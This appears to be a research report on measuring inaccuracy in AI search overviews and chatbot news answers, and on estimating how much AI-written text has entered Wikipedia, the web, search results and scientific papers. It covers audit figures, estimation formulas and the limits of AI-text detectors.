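The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims. For 4.1 percent of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with one another. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the other 7.0 percent, the researchers could not find the claim in the sources. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the site AXS, which none of its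 cited pages mentioned.

The total depends heavily on whether we count wrong answers or unsupported claims. An average overview makes 13 claims, of which about 1.4 are unsupported. If 78 million overviews appear every hour, that makes about 110 million unsupported claims an hour, or roughly 40 million if we count only contradictions and conflicts. In the table above, the same searches gave 7 million wrong answers. Readers who see any of these numbers in a headline need to know what it counts.

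An unsupported claim may still be true, and AXS may well have been selling the tickets. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 11.0 percent is an artefact of their method, because their software did not read social media or video sites, which overviews often cite. They calculate that if those unread pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews citing them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 percent. That assumption is too generous, because a video that supports a claim does not remove a contradiction on another cited page. Excusing only the claims that the software could not find on any page it read leaves about 6.7 percent.

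Checking weather claims produced a second artefact. Google takes temperatures from a live feed, but the researchers often fetched the cited forecast hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. As a result, fewer than half the claims in the climate category passed, although the overviews may have been correct when they appeared.

A claim can also match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. The Wikipedia page that Google cited for the Marley museum gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year. Some of the pages that overviews cite are AI-written.

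### Medical questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) measured support and accuracy separately in *Does the Citation Matter?*, so their audit shows how much the two can differ. In September 2026 they entered into Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic medical conversations. Physicians had written a marking scheme for each question, listing what a good answer should include and which mistakes it should avoid. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4 percent of the questions.

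Oumi's HallOumi model found support for 47.1 percent of the statements that the team could check against a cited page. The model was stricter than people, and after correcting for this the team estimated that 56.7 percent were supported, with a range from 45 to 69 percent. A fifth of all statements were factual but had no citation.

| Audit | Questions | Overviews checked | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
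| Webb | Difficult trivia | 1,609 | 67 percent |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 7,491 | 89 percent |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health | 3,474 | 47 percent (57 after correction) |

In the audit of trending searches, health had the best support of any topic, at 94.8 percent, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews. The worse result for health in the table must therefore have a cause other than the topic itself. HealthBench questions are long, with a median of 31 words, and many describe complicated cases. The audits also used different checking models and gave them different material. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google had highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page. I would compare rates only within a single audit.

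Measured accuracy depends heavily on what the grader checks for. When the marking scheme had a general item for factual errors, 93.4 percent of overviews passed. For 2,065 overviews, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of those overviews made one. Of the overviews that had passed the general check, 28 percent made such a claim, so a general check evidently misses many mistakes that a specialist can describe in advance. The 22.2 percent applies only to questions where physicians foresaw a particular mistake, but even if every other overview was faultless, the rate for the whole sample would be about 13 percent. GPT-4.1 did the grading, and it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other.

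Omissions, rather than outright errors, accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy marks the overviews lost. Such omissions are also careless speech, but a count of false statements misses them. The overviews did much better on the most urgent questions, directing people to emergency care with the right urgency 94.9 percent of the time.

The audit's most useful result for measurement is that an overview's score on the physicians' accuracy criteria had no relation to how well its statements were supported. Overviews without any citations did about as well as the rest. An auditor who finds fewer unsupported claims in next year's overviews therefore can't assume that fewer claims are false.

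### Questions about the news

People also ask chatbots about the news. The largest recent international test of their answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages.

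An October 2025 study found that 45 percent of AI assistants' answers about news had at least one significant issue. That figure should not be used as the rate of false statements, because it also counts sourcing problems. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. An answer that reports a vote correctly but credits the wrong newspaper has a sourcing problem but makes no false statement about the vote. Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues, at 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

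These results are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models behind the assistants. Even in 2025, the BBC saw some improvement over its own earlier round. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a newer test, in which Forum AI put over 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections still contained at least one factual error.

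The same set of answers can have a low error rate per claim and a high share of answers with at least one error. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that the whole answer is free of error is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so about a third of such answers contain a mistake. Longer answers will have a higher error rate per answer even if each claim is just as accurate.

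There is much less data on exposures. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) cites the Reuters Institute's annual survey, in which 10 percent of respondents used chatbots for news. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) covers a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that one in five people in Britain did so with AI. Ofcom asked about AI generally, so the two figures may not measure the same habit. Both surveys also count people, not answers, so somebody who asks about one headline a month counts the same as somebody who reads twenty answers a day. Without the number of answers, nobody can calculate an hourly total like the one for overviews.

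### What would people have read instead?

All the figures so far are gross. The net effect depends on what people would have read without the AI answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is a rare attempt to test both AI answers and the alternative with the same questions.

NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had recently spread. For each story they wrote a neutral question and a leading one. For instance, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

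*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent), compared with 18 of 120 results pages (15 percent) for search engines. When asked about the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise.

The comparison depends on how NPR defined failure. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link among several bad ones was enough to pass, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it. That favours the search engines. But the 7 percent failure rate for chatbots leaves out muddled answers. Chatbots gave a clear and correct debunking about three quarters of the time, so counting muddled answers as failures raises their rate to about 25 percent. Meta AI's answer about one false story involving Ukrainian soldiers attributed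 it to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. The 300 results also came from just 15 stories, so two or three awkward ones could account for much of the gap. On balance, the test is decent evidence that chatbots handle this kind of question at least as well as a page of links.

AI summaries above the search results did worse than either. Most of the 62 that NPR collected debunked the falsehood, but they failed more often than the ordinary links. The results differed greatly between companies. Google's overviews appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong.

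Google complained that NPR's questions were "rare", much as it had complained about SimpleQA. That is a fair reason not to multiply 7 percent by all the world's chatbot use, but it does not affect the comparison between chatbots and search engines on the same questions. After NPR reported the failed searches to Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, so anyone who repeats the test with the same questions will see an improvement even if Bing's answers to similar questions are no better.

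Tests of deliberate falsehoods can also mislead, because failing to debunk a story isn't the same as repeating it. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. The gap was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the reader uninformed but doesn't add to the number of false statements people see.

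Chatbots and AI overviews seem most vulnerable to misinformation where little reliable material exists. In research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, described by Abu-Fadel, models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76 percent of those that none had. Thomas Germain, a BBC presenter, exploited such a gap with a blog post that named him the winner of an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship for journalists. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists, according to the Miami Herald. An ordinary search might also have shown his post, though perhaps in a way that looked less authoritative.

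For searches unrelated to propaganda, the audits provide only indirect evidence, based on the quality of the pages that overviews cite. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But few people read a whole page of results, and in a comparison with the top link alone, the overviews' sites scored 0.74 and the top link 0.78. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five links were slightly better than the overviews' sources on four of six criteria. So overviews probably draw on better pages than a reader would find by browsing down the results, but slightly worse ones than a reader would find by clicking on the first link. Neither comparison covers people who wouldn't have clicked on any link.

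Suppose that 9 percent of the 78 million overviews an hour in the lowest estimate are wrong, which is about 7 million wrong answers an hour. If the pages people would otherwise have read are wrong 12 percent of the time, overviews reduce the number of wrong answers people see by about 2.3 million an hour. If those pages are wrong only 6 percent of the time, overviews increase it by about 2.3 million. None of these audits graded both the overviews and the alternatives on a representative sample of everyday searches, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth.

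## How can the amount of AI-written text in a source be estimated?

People also come across AI-written text without using a chatbot, in encyclopedia articles, web pages and scientific papers. A source people rely on for reference is contaminated when it contains false or unverified AI-written material. Researchers who study contamination usually start with prevalence, the share of a source's pages or sentences that a language model wrote or revised. Authors often don't disclose that they used a model, so researchers have to infer this share from the wording.

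### Marker words

Language models use certain words more often than people do, including showy ones like "delves" and ordinary ones like "these". The simplest method is to compare how many documents contained such marker words before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) searched the full text of papers in Dimensions, a large research database. The share of papers containing "additionally" never grew by more than 9 percent in a year between 2016 and 2022, but it grew by 20 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. A change in the database's coverage could cause a similar jump, so Gray also searched for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no reason to expect chatbots to overuse, and found almost no change. In 2024, about 730,000 more papers than expected, or 12 percent of that year's papers,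 contained at least two of eight marker words.

This excess is only a lower bound. A model can edit a paper without adding any of the words, and some of the papers it edits would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, found a way to go further. They fitted a straight line to the share of biomedical abstracts containing "these" from 2018 to 2022, and extended it to December 2025. The line predicted 33 percent, but the actual figure was 50 percent. If β is the share of abstracts that a model helped to write, then

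*observed rate = (1 − β) × human rate + β × AI rate*

which rearranges to

*β = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)*

Nobody knows the AI rate, because nobody knows which abstracts a model edited, but it can't be higher than 1. Using 1 gives the lowest estimate, 0.17 / 0.67, so a model helped with at least 25 percent of the abstracts.

To turn this bound into an estimate, the team looked for a group of words large enough that almost every AI-assisted abstract would contain at least one, making the group's true AI rate close to 1. If the group is too large, almost every human abstract also contains one of the words, leaving no difference to measure. The team therefore tried groups of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors and kept the highest remaining estimate. For December 2025, this gave 68 percent instead of 25 percent.

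In a simulation with a known answer, the method's estimate came within two percentage points of it. But the simulation gave the method the correct human rate, which the researchers have to extrapolate over three years in real data. It also drew each word independently, whereas Gray cites evidence that marker words cluster in the same papers. If they do, some AI-assisted papers contain none of them and the estimate is too low.

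Human writing is changing as well. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high. Others avoid the best-known markers. Gray notes that authors dropped several of these markers in spring 2024, just after researchers publicised them. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, and either could grow as more time passes after 2022.

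### The mixture estimator

Another way to deal with the unknown AI rate is to measure it on text that a model writes for the purpose. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews, the reports that experts write on papers submitted to a conference. They treated the reviews as a blend of human and AI sentences and estimated the AI fraction, α, in four steps:

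1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, which people must have written.
2. Give a language model the reviewed papers and the reviewing instructions, and have it write its own reviews.
3. For each adjective, calculate the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it.
4. Find the value of α that makes the adjectives in the new reviews most likely.

Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 2 percent of the new sentences, the best estimate is that 10 percent of them are AI-written, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. With hundreds of adjectives no single α will fit every one exactly, so the team chose the α that maximises

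*log-likelihood(α) = Σᵢ log[(1 − α) × P(xᵢ) + α × Q(xᵢ)]*

*P(xᵢ)* is the probability that a human-written sentence contains the adjectives in sentence *i* and no other adjectives, and *Q(xᵢ)* is the same probability for an AI-written sentence. The calculation does not classify individual sentences as human-written or AI-written.

The team tested the method by mixing known proportions of AI reviews into old human ones. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions. Having ChatGPT correct the grammar of human reviews barely changed α. But when ChatGPT expanded a human reviewer's bullet points into full paragraphs, the method counted the result as AI text.

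The estimate depends on the prompts and models that researchers use in the second step. If real users write different prompts, *Q* will be wrong. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two mixture studies of the same type of computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 35 percent and 18 percent.

The method can also report AI text where there is practically none. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied it to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. It attributed 13.1 percent of review articles and 1.9 percent of other papers to AI, while Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none. Without this check, they might have mistaken the ordinary style of review articles for heavy use of AI.

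### Correcting a classifier's count

Pangram is a classifier, so it judges each document separately. Its developers trained it on labelled examples of human and AI text. Other classifiers, such as the open tool Binoculars, measure how predictable the wording is to a language model. Researchers can run a classifier on every document in a collection and count the documents it flags, but the count includes the classifier's mistakes.

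Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone, so the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The flagged share therefore has two parts:

*flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

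*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a classifier with 80 percent sensitivity flags 600 of an encyclopedia's 10,000 articles, or 6 percent.

| | 1% false positive rate | 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles flagged | 506 | 107 |
| Human articles flagged | 94 | 493 |
| AI articles missed | 127 | 27 |
| True share of AI articles | 6.3% | 1.3% |

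Depending on the detector's false positive rate, the same 600 flags can mean that AI wrote 633 articles or only 133. If that rate were 6 percent, all 600 flags could be false positives.

Analysts therefore need a reliable estimate of a detector's false positive rate, which small tests can't provide. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, made no mistakes on 200 human texts. But a detector with a false positive rate of 1.5 percent would also make no mistakes on such a test about one time in twenty. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that, of the tools tested, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5 percent without losing accuracy.

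A detector that does well on a benchmark may do worse on the source being measured. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's open model on 5.1 million web pages, after setting it to flag 1 percent of the human text in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. The false positives clustered on particular websites, so page templates probably caused them. To check whether some of the old pages did contain early AI text, the team also ran Pangram's newer commercial model on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged.

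Old pages from the same source are therefore the best place to measure false positives. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false positive rate separately by language, length, type of web address and how well other sites linked to the page. They corrected each group before combining the results, so they didn't apply the error rate for English pages to bilingual ones.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because old pages contain no AI text. The team used collections of text known to come from language models and left out any that the detector had been trained on. Including them would have raised its apparent sensitivity from 72.5 to 89.9 percent and lowered the estimate of AI text by about a fifth. In languages other than English, the open model detected only 36 percent of AI texts. Those texts came from 2023 models and included no French, Spanish or Japanese, so its sensitivity to current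 AI text in those three languages is unknown.

### Detectors on Wikipedia's editing tasks

Most benchmarks test detectors on text that a model wrote from a simple prompt, such as a request for a whole article, but Wikipedia editors often use models for narrower tasks. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) used six models to write the opening of a section, continue a paragraph, summarise an article, and rewrite biased text neutrally, in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. It paired the results with human text, so a detector that guessed would be right half the time.

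In English, four ready-made detectors were right more than 93 percent of the time on whole articles, but only 47 to 73 percent of the time on the editing tasks. Detectors trained on these tasks did better, with about 91 percent on English summaries and 85 percent on continued paragraphs, but they were right only 64 percent of the time on single English sentences that a model had made more neutral. A detector trained on whole articles relied heavily on formatting symbols, which helps explain why such training transferred poorly to editing tasks.

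These results limit what the correction formula can do. When half the test texts are human, sensitivity and specificity add up to twice the accuracy, so the formula's denominator equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The denominator is 0.86 at 93 percent accuracy and 0.2 at 60 percent, where an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of five points in the estimate. At 50 percent accuracy, the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information about the true share.

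TSM-Bench did not test Pangram or GPTZero, and its texts came from models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. It provides strong evidence that recognising whole AI-written articles is not enough reason to trust a detector, but weaker evidence about the best detectors available now.

### Paraphrase, translation and light editing

Much of the text people now publish is written partly by humans and partly by AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test of detectors on human abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of them, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the analyst wants to count. An analyst studying writing habits may well want to include edited abstracts, but they matter less to a study of false claims, since correcting grammar rarely adds a claim.

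Some detectors have a "mixed" label for such cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting "mixed" as AI raised false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, sharply in Pangram's case. An analyst who changes the definition of AI text therefore has to measure the error rates again.

Paraphrasing can cause detectors to miss AI-written text or to flag human-written text as AI. In the test on abstracts, the detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites that had been reworded again to look human. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that paraphrasing human-written text raised the false positive rate of several open detectors from 1 percent to between 14 and 20 percent.

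AI text that imitates a particular author is also harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on plain AI text and on AI text that copied an author's style. The detectors missed at most 0.7 percent of the plain text, according to The Decoder, but Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 10 percent of the imitations.

Translation also complicates these estimates, because when a model translates a person's Portuguese article into English, the claims are human but the wording is AI. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. Pangram lists a false positive rate of 0.01 percent for English academic writing and 0.17 percent after Google Translate, but the second figure reflects a single mistake in 600 texts. TSM-Bench did not test translation, an important gap for an encyclopedia whose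 editors translate articles between languages.

Very short additions are also hard to classify. The business school Chicago Booth reports that the commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words. Many encyclopedia edits are shorter than that.

### Checking whether the text is true

To measure contamination, an auditor has to draw a sample of claims and check whether they are true. Even a perfect count of AI text would not be enough, because AI-written text can be accurate and human-written text can be wrong. None of the prevalence estimates above included such a check.

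The auditor first decides what the sample should represent, such as every article in an encyclopedia or every article view. A simple random sample of articles would contain few of the popular ones. Visokay and colleagues solved a similar problem by sorting websites into six tiers based on how well other sites linked to them. They took all of the roughly 900 sites in the top tier and a random selection from the others, then drew random pages from each site and recorded each page's chance of selection. An auditor can weight each page by the inverse of this chance, so that a page with a 1 in 100 chance stands for 100 pages. For an encyclopedia, the tiers could be based on readership, with separate groups for articles that a classifier flagged and those it did not.

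Next, the auditor splits each selected article into atomic claims and picks a few at random, because checkers left to choose for themselves would probably pick the suspicious ones. Taking many claims from one article is inefficient, since a careless writer's mistakes tend to come together. For *n* claims, with *m* from each article, the sample is worth only

*effective number of claims = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

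where *ρ* measures how strongly errors in the same article go together. If *ρ* is 0.1, then 1,000 claims taken ten at a time from 100 articles are worth about 526 independent ones. Taking two claims from each of 500 articles would be worth about 909.

Two people then check every claim separately, without knowing whether the classifier flagged the article. They mark it true, false or impossible to verify, using evidence beyond the article's own citations. They record separately whether the cited source supports the claim and how much harm believing it could do. A third person settles disagreements. The auditor should report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Elazar and Antoniak reached 0.85 when they sorted 200 papers into reviews and other papers, but agreement on whether a claim is false may well be lower. The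 checkers will miss omissions unless experts list in advance what an article ought to include, as physicians did for the health questions in Agnoli and colleagues' audit.

The last step is to compare the share of false claims in flagged and unflagged articles, which the classifier's mistakes also distort. Suppose 10 percent of claims in AI articles are false, compared with 5 percent in human ones. In the table above, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, 506 of the 600 flagged articles are AI-written, so about 9.2 percent of their claims are false. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, only 107 of the 600 are AI-written, and the figure falls to 5.9 percent. In the second case, an auditor who overlooked the false positives would conclude that AI articles were nearly as accurate as human ones, although they contained twice the share of false claims.

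The auditor should also compare flagged articles with unflagged ones on similar topics. If people use AI mostly for obscure subjects, where articles were already unreliable, the flagged articles would contain more errors no matter who had written them.

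## How far have encyclopedias, web search results and scientific papers been contaminated?

The share of AI-written text on Wikipedia, on the web and in scientific papers has grown quickly since 2022, but there is much less evidence about how much of that text is wrong. Most researchers have measured only how common it is. The most informative check of AI text against its sources covers 178 Wikipedia articles, many of them written by students.

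### Wikipedia

Wikipedia had machine-written articles before it had text from chatbots. The site's first bot turned American census results into articles. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), automatic methods produced more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. Researchers studying AI text in those editions therefore can't assume that people wrote all the text added before 2022.

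In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles were AI-generated. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, after setting each to flag about 1 percent of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 5.4 percent of the new articles, or 4.4 percent after subtracting the expected 1 percent of false positives. The researchers call this a lower bound because it doesn't count AI-generated articles that the detectors missed.

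Both detectors flagged the same 45 articles. Eight promoted something such as a business or website, and eight pushed a political view. One user changed the listed result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and an hour later created an article on the subject that both detectors classed as AI-written. Other flagged articles, on subjects such as snake breeds and fungi, were well structured and had good citations. On average, the flagged articles had fewer footnotes per sentence than other new ones (0.67 against 0.97), but Brooks and colleagues did not check whether the articles' claims were true.

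*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* puts the influence of language models at about 1 percent in certain categories of articles. The figure could be higher for new articles, since most of the encyclopedia predates ChatGPT.

Wiki Education, a non-profit whose courses bring in about 19 percent of new active editors on English Wikipedia, used the AI detector Pangram to check all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, January 2026). Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT, and about half the staff spent a month reviewing those articles and their sources. Only 7 percent of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited a real, relevant-looking source for a claim it did not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this defect.

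The review is good evidence that the articles were unreliable, but it doesn't show how many of their claims were false, since an unsupported claim may still be true. We also can't say how much of the failure rate to blame on AI, because students who write without it misread sources too, and staff reviewed only the flagged articles, which left no comparison group. At least 119 flagged articles failed verification, about 4 percent of all 3,078 articles.

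In autumn 2025 Wiki Education began checking participants' edits almost as they made them and emailing those whose text Pangram flagged. Based on past trends, it had expected about 25 percent of participants to add AI text to live articles, but Pangram flagged live edits by only 5 percent. Wiki Education's follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the flagged share of everything students wrote, including drafts, had dropped to just above 10 percent. Some of this drop may be due to Pangram missing more AI text, because students could learn to reword it until the emails stopped. Wiki Education says it has no good way to assess how much AI text Pangram misses.

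The problem looks far worse in some small languages. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own audit of the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, found machine-translated passages in more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences. The volunteers' figures are impressions rather than counts from a random sample, but even half those figures would be several times the English estimate. Detectors are also unreliable in many languages other than English, so measuring the damage requires fluent speakers to read the articles.

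*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2026) offers indirect evidence of poor quality in Wikipedia. Its quality filters removed placeholder articles, text in the wrong language and large amounts of bot-written material. Language models trained on the remaining text mostly performed as well as or better than models trained on all of it, with the largest gains for the weakest editions.

Some Korean Wikipedia editors use WikiVault, a tool built on a language model. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) links to a category page for WikiVault articles whose translation nobody has reviewed. If editors keep such a category up to date, anyone can count the unreviewed articles directly, without an AI-text detector.

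Estimating the AI-written share of Grokipedia also doesn't require a detector, because the share is close to 100 percent by design. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia with roughly 800,000 machine-written articles, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Only checking its claims can show how reliable it is.

### Wikipedia's rules and its deletion logs

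Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In August 2025 the English edition adopted a rule, criterion G15, that lets administrators delete unreviewed AI articles at once. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, the rule applies if the text contains a leftover chatbot phrase, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or cites invented or irrelevant sources, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

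On 20 March 2026 editors went further and banned using language models to write or rewrite article content (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) quotes Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, on the danger of AI agents that can edit around the clock. Earlier that month a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. The German edition had passed a ban in February by 208 votes to 108, and critics there objected that nobody could enforce it without reliable detection.

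Both editions still allow AI-assisted translation, which can also introduce errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a dispute over OKA, an organisation whose translators use chatbots. Editors decided not to ban its translations, but they will block any OKA translator who receives four warnings in six months for content that fails verification and then adds more such content.

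Wikipedia logs each deletion with a time and usually a reason, so a researcher can count the articles deleted each month under G15, the criterion for unreviewed AI text. Dividing that count by the number of articles created gives a lower bound on the share of new articles that are unreviewed AI text. The log also helps to show how long such articles last.

The bound may be very low, because G15 covers only the most careless cases. Of the 178 flagged articles in Wiki Education's review, about 12 cited fake sources, while at least 119 failed verification. An administrator could have deleted only about one in ten of the unreliable articles under G15, unless the others contained a chatbot phrase. The log also omits AI text that editors remove without deleting the whole article, which may be how they handle most violations of the newer ban.

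Deletions also rise when volunteers look harder for AI text, just as incident counts rise when journalists look harder for incidents. English Wikipedia's clean-up project has more than 200 registered volunteers, and their number and enthusiasm will vary. To find out whether AI text itself is increasing, researchers would need to check a random sample of new articles every month, using the same sample size and method each time.

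### The web

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written range from 10 percent to about half, mostly because the studies measure different things. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share of all pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled English pages from the same archive for the Pew Research Center. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at newly published English sites. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's count of new articles. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole sites and counted those whose prose is mostly AI-written.

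| Source | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios | New English articles | Early 2025 to early 2026 | About 50% |
| He and Govindan | Newly archived English sites, mostly AI-written | January to July 2026 | 21% |

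The AI share is higher among new pages than in the full collection because the full collection includes decades of older text. In the Pew Research Center sample, over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew estimates are 10 to 15 percent of the total.

The gap between 24 and 10 percent is harder to explain, since both teams used Pangram's open model on the same archive. Pew reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for the detector's mistakes. Only about 1 percent of Pew's .com pages from before ChatGPT were flagged, so false positives can't have inflated the figure by much, but the detector may have missed much of the AI text. I would trust the corrected figure more.

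The most widely linked sites contain the least AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6 percent of pages on the most central sites, such as the Internet Archive's and the European Union's, contain AI text, compared with 27.5 percent on the least central, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers. Pew found signs of AI on about 10 percent of .com pages, but about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. So the sites people are most likely to use for reference seem less affected than average, and much of the AI text may be advertising copy that few people would consult for facts.

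Of these five projects, only Dolezal and colleagues' included a fact-check. A language model extracted up to five claims from each sampled page, and 50 paid annotators searched for evidence. Months with more AI text did not have a higher share of refuted claims (r = −0.19, p = 0.27). Yet 75 percent of the American adults surveyed leaned towards agreeing that they came across false information more often as AI text spread.

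This result is only weak evidence that AI text is as accurate as human text, because the test was small. Each annotator checked five articles, which makes at most 1,250 claims over 33 months, or about 38 a month. Suppose 5 percent of claims on human pages are false and 10 percent on AI pages. When AI pages reach 35 percent of all pages, the overall error rate rises from 5 to 6.75 percent, so the annotators would find an average of 2.6 false claims a month instead of 1.9. Random variation would usually hide a difference that small. Comparing AI pages directly with human ones would have been a stronger test, because it would have used all the claims in a single comparison.

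The team found that AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were. If the AI pages also repeat the same mistakes, people who read different pages will pick up the same errors, and those errors won't cancel out.

### Search results

A false page does little harm if nobody finds it, so search results measure exposure better than a crawl of the whole web. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) examined the top 20 Bing results for the titles of 2,000 articles from the how-to site wikiHow. Of the 10,232 sites it could classify, 9.96 percent were dominated by AI text. The study found no significant evidence that Bing ranked those sites lower.

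He and Govindan ran a larger test of 10,000 searches between February and August 2025. This time 13.6 percent of the sites were mostly AI-written, and 44 percent of searches returned at least one such site in the top ten. The median rank of the AI sites was 12, compared with 11 for the rest. The researchers rebuilt their classifier between the two studies, so the increase from 10 to 13.6 percent may not be a real trend.

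Both studies cover only how-to questions on Bing, and the larger one could classify only 31 percent of the sites that appeared. The classifier mislabels 0.12 percent of human sites as AI-generated, but it relies on the open detector Binoculars, which can miss text from newer models. The classifier missed all 67 sites that the team made with a new version of the website builder Wix in September 2026, and every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The same method would therefore undercount AI sites much more today than it did in 2025.

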